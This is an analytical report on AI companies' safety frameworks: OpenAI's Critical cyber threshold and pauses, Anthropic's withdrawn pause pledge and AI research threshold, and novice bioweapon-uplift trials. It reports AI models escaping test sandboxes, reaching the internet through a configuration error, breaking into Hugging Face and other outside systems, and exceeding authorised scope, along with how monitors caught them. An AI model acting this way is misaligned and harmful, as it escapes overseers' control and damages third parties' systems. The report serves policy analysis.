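The opposing case starts with OpenAI's own description of Critical. The framework warns that a model able to exploit all software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. OpenAI released such a model 27 days after first admitting that it might have one. By 27 October it had released a second, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ordinary subscribers and developers at half the price of the earlier Terra model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Terra keeps Astra's protections and that OpenAI's example of its use was reading invoices. Critical plainly doesn't mean that a model's existence is intolerable if companies can use one for routine office work.

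The halt clause had little effect of its own. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. After 7 August, OpenAI stopped Astra work that fell short of the new controls but continued work that met them. By the time it formally declared the model Critical, it had written new requirements and restarted the large run. OpenAI may well have satisfied the clause, which requires only that it specify adequate standards. But OpenAI chooses the standards and decides when a suspicion becomes a finding. The 2025 framework lists security controls for High models in some detail but has no equivalent list for Critical ones, so an outsider cannot compare what OpenAI did with a standard it had set in advance.

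OpenAI also missed a target that attracted less attention. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. The expectation was sensible because the framework had left the Critical standards unfinished, but Astra reached Critical before the update.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the company followed its release rule as written, but the rule never treated Critical as intolerable. Under the Seoul commitments, a risk is intolerable if the company cannot adequately mitigate it. OpenAI applies this by judging whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it has published no figure or test result that would force it to conclude that they do not. If Astra had refused 80% of the jailbreaks instead of 91.5%, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the framework would have blocked the release.

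The Global Call for AI Red Lines had used OpenAI's halt clause as an example of a red line. Astra is a good reason to remove it from the campaign's examples.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI did hold back a model that autumn, but because of its behaviour in testing rather than a capability threshold. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

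The earlier Astra had crossed the highest capability threshold and went on sale, but OpenAI kept its successor inside the company because of how it behaved. Good behaviour is one of the safeguards a Critical model needs, so an equally capable but less obedient model carries more residual risk. A capability threshold could not have distinguished between the two models.

The decision suggests that OpenAI is willing to give up a release, which counts against the most cynical view of its framework. But the framework has no threshold for obedience. Astra bypassed 19% of warnings, and OpenAI accepted that rate. It has not published a rate it would have rejected, so the public cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was or how much it must improve.

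Another incident had already interrupted training that month. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet from a supposedly isolated research system. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

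OpenAI had also replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because the designers already knew what had happened. September's quick alert is therefore better evidence that the monitoring works, though it is also evidence that the isolation OpenAI had strengthened in August still had a hole.

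No rule set the length of these pauses or the conditions for ending them. OpenAI stopped when something went wrong and resumed when it was satisfied with the repairs. That may be good engineering, but a company under more commercial pressure could pause for much less time without breaking any commitment.

### Safety cases and an overdue revision

On 18 August, OpenAI promised a revised framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the work was under way. No new version appears to have come out by early December, and Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 text in late October. OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but only to explain how its practices fit new laws, and the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

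In the meantime, OpenAI has changed its practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trusts the model least and relies on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the system so that engineers can find its weak points. Once employees or customers use a model for real work, it needs wider access, so its alignment and the controls on its actions matter more.

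These reviews correct a weakness in the framework, which requires safeguards during development mainly for Critical models. The Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Reviews at every stage take place whether or not anyone has noticed that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which shift the burden of proof because a missing test result counts against the model. How much they help depends on how strong the safety argument has to be. When OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The November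 post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage, which is looser than the 2025 rule that the group reviews every release the framework covers.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complained that the company had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing in September without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. They suggested basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

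Perplexity would give every company a similar measure, and it would be harder to argue about than "many hardened real-world critical systems". But like a compute threshold, it is a weak indicator of any particular danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Companies could use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they would still need tests like those OpenAI ran on Astra to establish what the model can do.

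Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model. By OpenAI's measurements, Astra is harder to monitor than the model it replaced, so a strict version of their proposal might have stopped Astra's release.

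## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It retained the promise through several revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then withdrew it on 24 February 2026. In November, the company announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The rewritten policy probably did not require a pause, but Anthropic delayed its next model.

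### Looser rules under the old promise

The revisions of 2024 and 2025 kept the promise to pause but relaxed many of the rules for deciding when a pause was due. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these changes.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It dropped the sixfold buffer it had meant to keep between tested models and dangerous ones because evaluation was not yet precise enough to support it. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It turned the self-replication threshold, which had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, into a checkpoint that led to further testing and faster preparation.

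Some of this was sensible. Deadlines every three months had made teams test often rather than well, and Anthropic admitted that it had still finished one round three days late and left basic techniques out of some evaluations. But a company that makes a new argument for each model can persuade itself much more easily than one that must report a score on a fixed test.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that people trying to build weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3.

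Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the central promise, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

### What ended and what stayed

Version 3.0 removed that commitment. The table shows where the main duties stood by version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

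| Status | Duty |
|---|---|
| Ended | Not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Ended | To use fixed lists of safeguards for future safety levels |
| Kept | To have an officer responsible for the policy, a protected channel for reporting violations, and board approval for changes |
| Kept | To maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse |
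| New | To publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |
| Depends on competitors | To delay development and deployment until safeguards are good enough |

The promises to delay apply in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match those competitors' protections, and delay until it does.

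Most likely, though, several companies will be close together, and at least one will have weak safeguards or reveal too little for anyone to judge them. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It also has not promised to delay a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but falls short of "highly capable", since that term refers only to the AI research threshold. For weapons risks, it plans to keep its existing protections and extend them to more uses.

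The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Version 3.4 is looser, because Anthropic can continue even if no competitor has released such a model, unless it has clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, and writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

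The new duties constrain Anthropic somewhat. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible officer decide alone.

One Roadmap goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Public deadlines can evidently get work done, but Anthropic chooses goals it thinks are achievable and doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

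### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others carried on, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, advocated the change. Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

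The argument assumes that rivals would continue. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, but each time because of its own models' behaviour, and it later complained of the competitive disadvantage. Leading developers will evidently pause for a few weeks when their own models alarm them, but none has yet paused because a competitor did.

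The argument also assumes that being in the lead improves safety. How much it does depends on the size of the lead and what the company does with it. A company six months ahead could pause for three months and still be in front, so the argument only rules out pauses longer than the lead. If the careful company is the fastest, it sets the pace, and its rivals have a reason to cut corners to keep up. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to potential investors as its competitive advantage while warning the public about it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

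Anthropic's position on whether a company can advance safety from second place is not entirely consistent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft AI bill, that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord. But Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that a company in second place can still draw others towards better practices.

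The weakest assumption is that a promise to pause would not influence anyone else. The 2023 policy clearly did influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei describes how this influence works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But the policy did not persuade any rival to make a firm and lasting promise to stop, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that its example had reached the limit of its influence.

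Critics answer that a threshold is not a limit if a company can set it aside because of competition. A company is most tempted to take risks when its rivals are close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires it to delay. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also argued that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance.

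Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, and Anthropic's defenders can cite that warning. But reserving the right to revise a promise is different from writing a condition into it. If Anthropic had made the pause conditional in 2023, its employees and rivals would have known what the pause depended on.

There is a strong case against one company pausing indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a short pause or a promise to stop at a stated point if named competitors do the same. Anthropic's second commitment is close to such a promise, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic judges that evidence.

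### A line in numbers

The threshold that makes a model "highly capable" is about automating AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second case has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate, over at least three generations of models, that it saw before AI contributed significantly.
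2. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more computing power would not count.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a single year must bring that much to meet the threshold.

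Anthropic has adjusted the definition twice since February. Version 3.0's definition referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic ruled out that reading because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In July it also ruled out measuring the doubling against what would have happened without AI. If AI kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate, the threshold would not be met, because progress would not be accelerating.

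Both changes have a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company's models were approaching it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier, lower AI research threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

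During an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR measured how much the capability gains of the company's models had accelerated. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled.

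METR also concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration and that training computation was not growing faster. It saw no major bottleneck ahead. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

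### From "not reached" to "met"

Anthropic did not treat the threshold as reached when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the model's system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That minimum is less than a doubling, but the estimate does not rule one out.

The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The two findings are compatible because one measures a share of the work and the other measures speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude also helps people with the other 74%, which increases the speed-up, but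 its own share takes time and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Employees' estimates show how far productivity and progress can diverge. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they greatly exaggerated, Anthropic would probably have crossed a threshold based on doubled productivity some time ago.

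Anthropic changed its position within two months. In its prospectus for a stock market flotation, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a further amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two findings can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

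The threshold may have been crossed much earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed it. If they had, the warning came almost four months late, a serious delay for a threshold meant to detect acceleration early.

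Meeting the threshold does not seem to have obliged Anthropic to stop. The first promise to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor is safe. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed safeguards stronger than ASL-3 before going ahead. It now only recommends such safeguards to the industry as a whole, including security against the best-resourced attackers and against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic has set itself several related goals, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work, but does not guarantee that it will meet them.

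### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down more than once since withdrawing the promise. In a 31 August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Claude models had by then broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The pause covered only part of the company's training, and no capability threshold triggered it.

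Twelve days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He proposed evaluators embedded in every company, joint regulation of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with it. Anthropic itself did not immediately slow down. METR found that the company finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October.

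A clearer pause came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that no safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

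This is better evidence of restraint than the summer pause, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong. It also acted alone, which is hard to square with the argument it had made in February. Anthropic evidently thought six weeks was too short to hand the lead to a careless rival. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading proves little, especially for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier, but it suggests that investors will not always punish a pause.

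The pause does less to reduce the risk behind the AI research threshold. Models that Anthropic uses internally are driving the acceleration, and researchers can keep using them while public releases are paused. The later training date and the 14-day wait address the problem more directly, but that wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to impose. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors.

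Amodei presented the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can extend, shorten or drop them without breaking its policy. It has not published a test result that it would use to choose among these options. The old promise had many loopholes, but an employee or a journalist could at least have asked whether Anthropic had the required safeguards before it resumed. In January they will have to rely on the company's judgement that six weeks was enough.

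UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has told investors it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it may revise the policy to preserve human control. Anthropic could easily add a fixed waiting period, and outsiders could check compliance from dated records.

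## Testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking by giving it a browser to attack and seeing whether it broke in. A biological threshold is harder to test because it depends on people as well as the model. Testers have to find out what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help, without letting anyone make a weapon.

Frameworks have nevertheless converged on such a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls it "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would need. Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards for this threshold by July 2025, before anyone had finished a large trial testing whether novices do better in a laboratory with a model's help.

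### Who gets help, and compared with what

The table compares the current wordings of three companies. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons.

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CB-1 | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Actors with low to medium resources |
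| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
| How much help | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the attacker by education, while Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources. A virologist with a doctorate and no money would fit Google DeepMind's definition but would not be a novice under OpenAI's. The three companies' thresholds also cover different parts of an attack. A laboratory trial is most relevant to OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating the threat, and covers only part of Anthropic's, which includes obtaining and using the weapon.

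OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases can't change the baseline. Researchers can approximate it by letting participants use today's internet with language models blocked, although today's websites and videos may be more helpful than those of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a fixed baseline, the best AI of 2023, only for its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

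None of the three companies quantifies the help or specifies how many novices must succeed. A model could be said to "enable" novices whether it got one in 10,000 of them to a working weapon or half of them. Even the lower rate could be dangerous if millions of people used the model, but no trial of a realistic size would detect it.

Google DeepMind includes CBRN weapons in its lower tier of tracked levels, so it should start paying attention to them sooner. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because biological threats could be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry might therefore get too low a rating for chemical risk.

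### Question benchmarks and expert red-teaming

The evidence that is easiest to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on topics such as laboratory troubleshooting. A company can run them on every new model and compare the scores. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot help a novice much. A high score is harder to interpret because experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also do not test manual skill or work that takes weeks.

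OpenAI's framework lets the company's Safety Advisory Group clear a model on benchmark scores alone if they are below preset levels. This was a sensible way to save effort when models scored poorly. But frontier models now outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so the scores alone are no longer enough to decide whether to clear a model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model, often with its refusals removed, and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. They can ask follow-up questions and spot a small error that would ruin an experiment. But experts may get more out of the model than a novice would, because they supply knowledge that a novice lacks. They may also underrate help with steps they find obvious. Without a comparison group, they can judge whether an answer is good but can't measure how much better a novice would do with it. When Anthropic assessed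 Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used its own expert red-teaming and an exercise with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model, then compare the results. In 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND each published a study comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with the model. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and they tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work.

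Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it examined, although OpenAI had studied an earlier model in 2024.

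Groups of ten are small. If the graders had only passed or failed each plan, a rise from two passes in ten to seven in ten would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level. Grading with a detailed rubric gives more information about each person, but the result still depends heavily on who is in each group.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants worked in a laboratory near Boston between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions and attended for more than 22,000 hours in total.

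The researchers gave 153 people four hours of training in using language models, then assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Participants then attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They knew the goals but had no instructions, so they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

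Hong and colleagues preregistered the number of people who completed the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

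The trial had so few successes that two more in the group with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 27% and 12%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

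Other results were more favourable to the models. In one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended regularly (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is weaker because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with models than without.

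The models evidently helped people start tasks more than finish them. In one core task, the models often gave wrong answers, and people who relied on them ordered materials sooner but no more accurately. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell task. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

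The trial suggests that benchmarks can overstate how much a model helps a novice. OpenAI's o3, one of the models tested, had already outscored most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, but access to it and competing models did not noticeably help novices finish the core sequence.

### Applying a threshold of two

Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of completing a typical laboratory task. No framework contains this rule, but critics of vague thresholds ask for this sort of numerical rule.

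Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered measure, but other versions of the analysis gave broadly similar estimates.

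The estimate of 1.42 is below the invented threshold of 2, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, is above it. The models would pass if the company compared the estimate with the threshold, and fail if it used the upper end, which is safer for severe risks. If the uncertainty has the usual skewed shape for ratios (a log-normal distribution), there is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above 2. Hong and colleagues write that their upper bound likely rules out effects above 2.62, which would be enough to pass a threshold of 3 but not the one in this example.

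The trial would have needed at least three times as many people to bring the upper end below 2 with the same estimate. It might have needed many more, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, and recruiting more people does not remove that part.

The company would also have to decide whether its threshold applied to each task or to the whole process. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues did not find this compounding, as they estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a threshold of 2 per task could still allow a much larger increase over the whole process.

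The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This whole interval is above the invented threshold, and it begins almost exactly where Hong and colleagues' interval ends. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

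The two results are compatible because designing something on a computer is different from making it by hand. The laboratory trial is more relevant to a threshold about creating a weapon. The computer tasks matter more if an attacker already has laboratory skills or can hire someone who does.

Hong and colleagues' trial may overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It may also understate the danger, because a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work, learn to use the models better or add specialised tools. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

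### Trials with 2026 models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so its results were also out of date when they came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. No randomised trial in a physical laboratory appears to have used a 2026 model yet. The newer trials that companies have published cover written work, including one on "creative biology" in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

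A trial for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested how well people could write a virology protocol. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68, about 2.5 times as high, for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by Opus 4.6.

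This is a substantial improvement between two models released about two months apart. But a protocol with four critical mistakes would presumably fail, and a novice might not find the mistakes even after several attempts in a laboratory. The 2025 trial tested whether a better protocol leads to more finished experiments, but it used older models and its result was inconclusive. The answer may be different for Mythos Preview.

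Laboratory trials are also slow. One like Hong and colleagues' takes at least two months in the laboratory, plus time for recruitment and analysis, while companies release new models every few months. A company could wait for the results before each release, but none has promised to. More realistically, it could run a large trial every year or so and use the results to calibrate the cheaper tests. If novices' success in the laboratory rose with their scores on written protocols, those scores would become a more credible warning.

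### How "cannot rule out" became the trigger

The companies had to make decisions before such evidence existed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after running question benchmarks, expert red-teaming and its small planning trial. The company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its ASL-3 safeguards are meant to address (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). It activated those safeguards without finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

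OpenAI took the same approach two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High in biology (Fortune, 2025).

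OpenAI's framework provides for starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI went further and applied the High safeguards in full.

Other companies now use similar language. Meta said it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached its high level for chemical and biological risk, and OpenAI used the same words about Astra's hacking abilities before formally rating them Critical. Anthropic's post on the February 2026 rewrite of its policy still used biology to illustrate an if-then commitment. For Opus 4, the condition that triggered the commitment had in effect become that Anthropic could not show the model was below the threshold.

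This reverses the burden of proof. A trial of ten people will rarely prove anything, so if a company needs evidence that a model is dangerous before it strengthens safeguards, poor tests make stronger safeguards less likely. If it instead needs evidence that the model is safe, poor tests lead to stronger safeguards, which gives the company a reason to pay for better tests.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

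By 2026, Anthropic was more confident that its models had reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, says that the model had "likely crossed" CB-1 and that its information could save even experts substantial time. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

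A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

A randomised trial of this threshold would be very hard to run. It would naturally compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. If there are 300 such specialists in the world, a trial with 50 of them would have to recruit one in six. Anthropic therefore has to rely mostly on smaller studies and expert judgement.

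Despite serious doubt, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. By contrast, when Anthropic was in doubt about Opus 4, it acted as if the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

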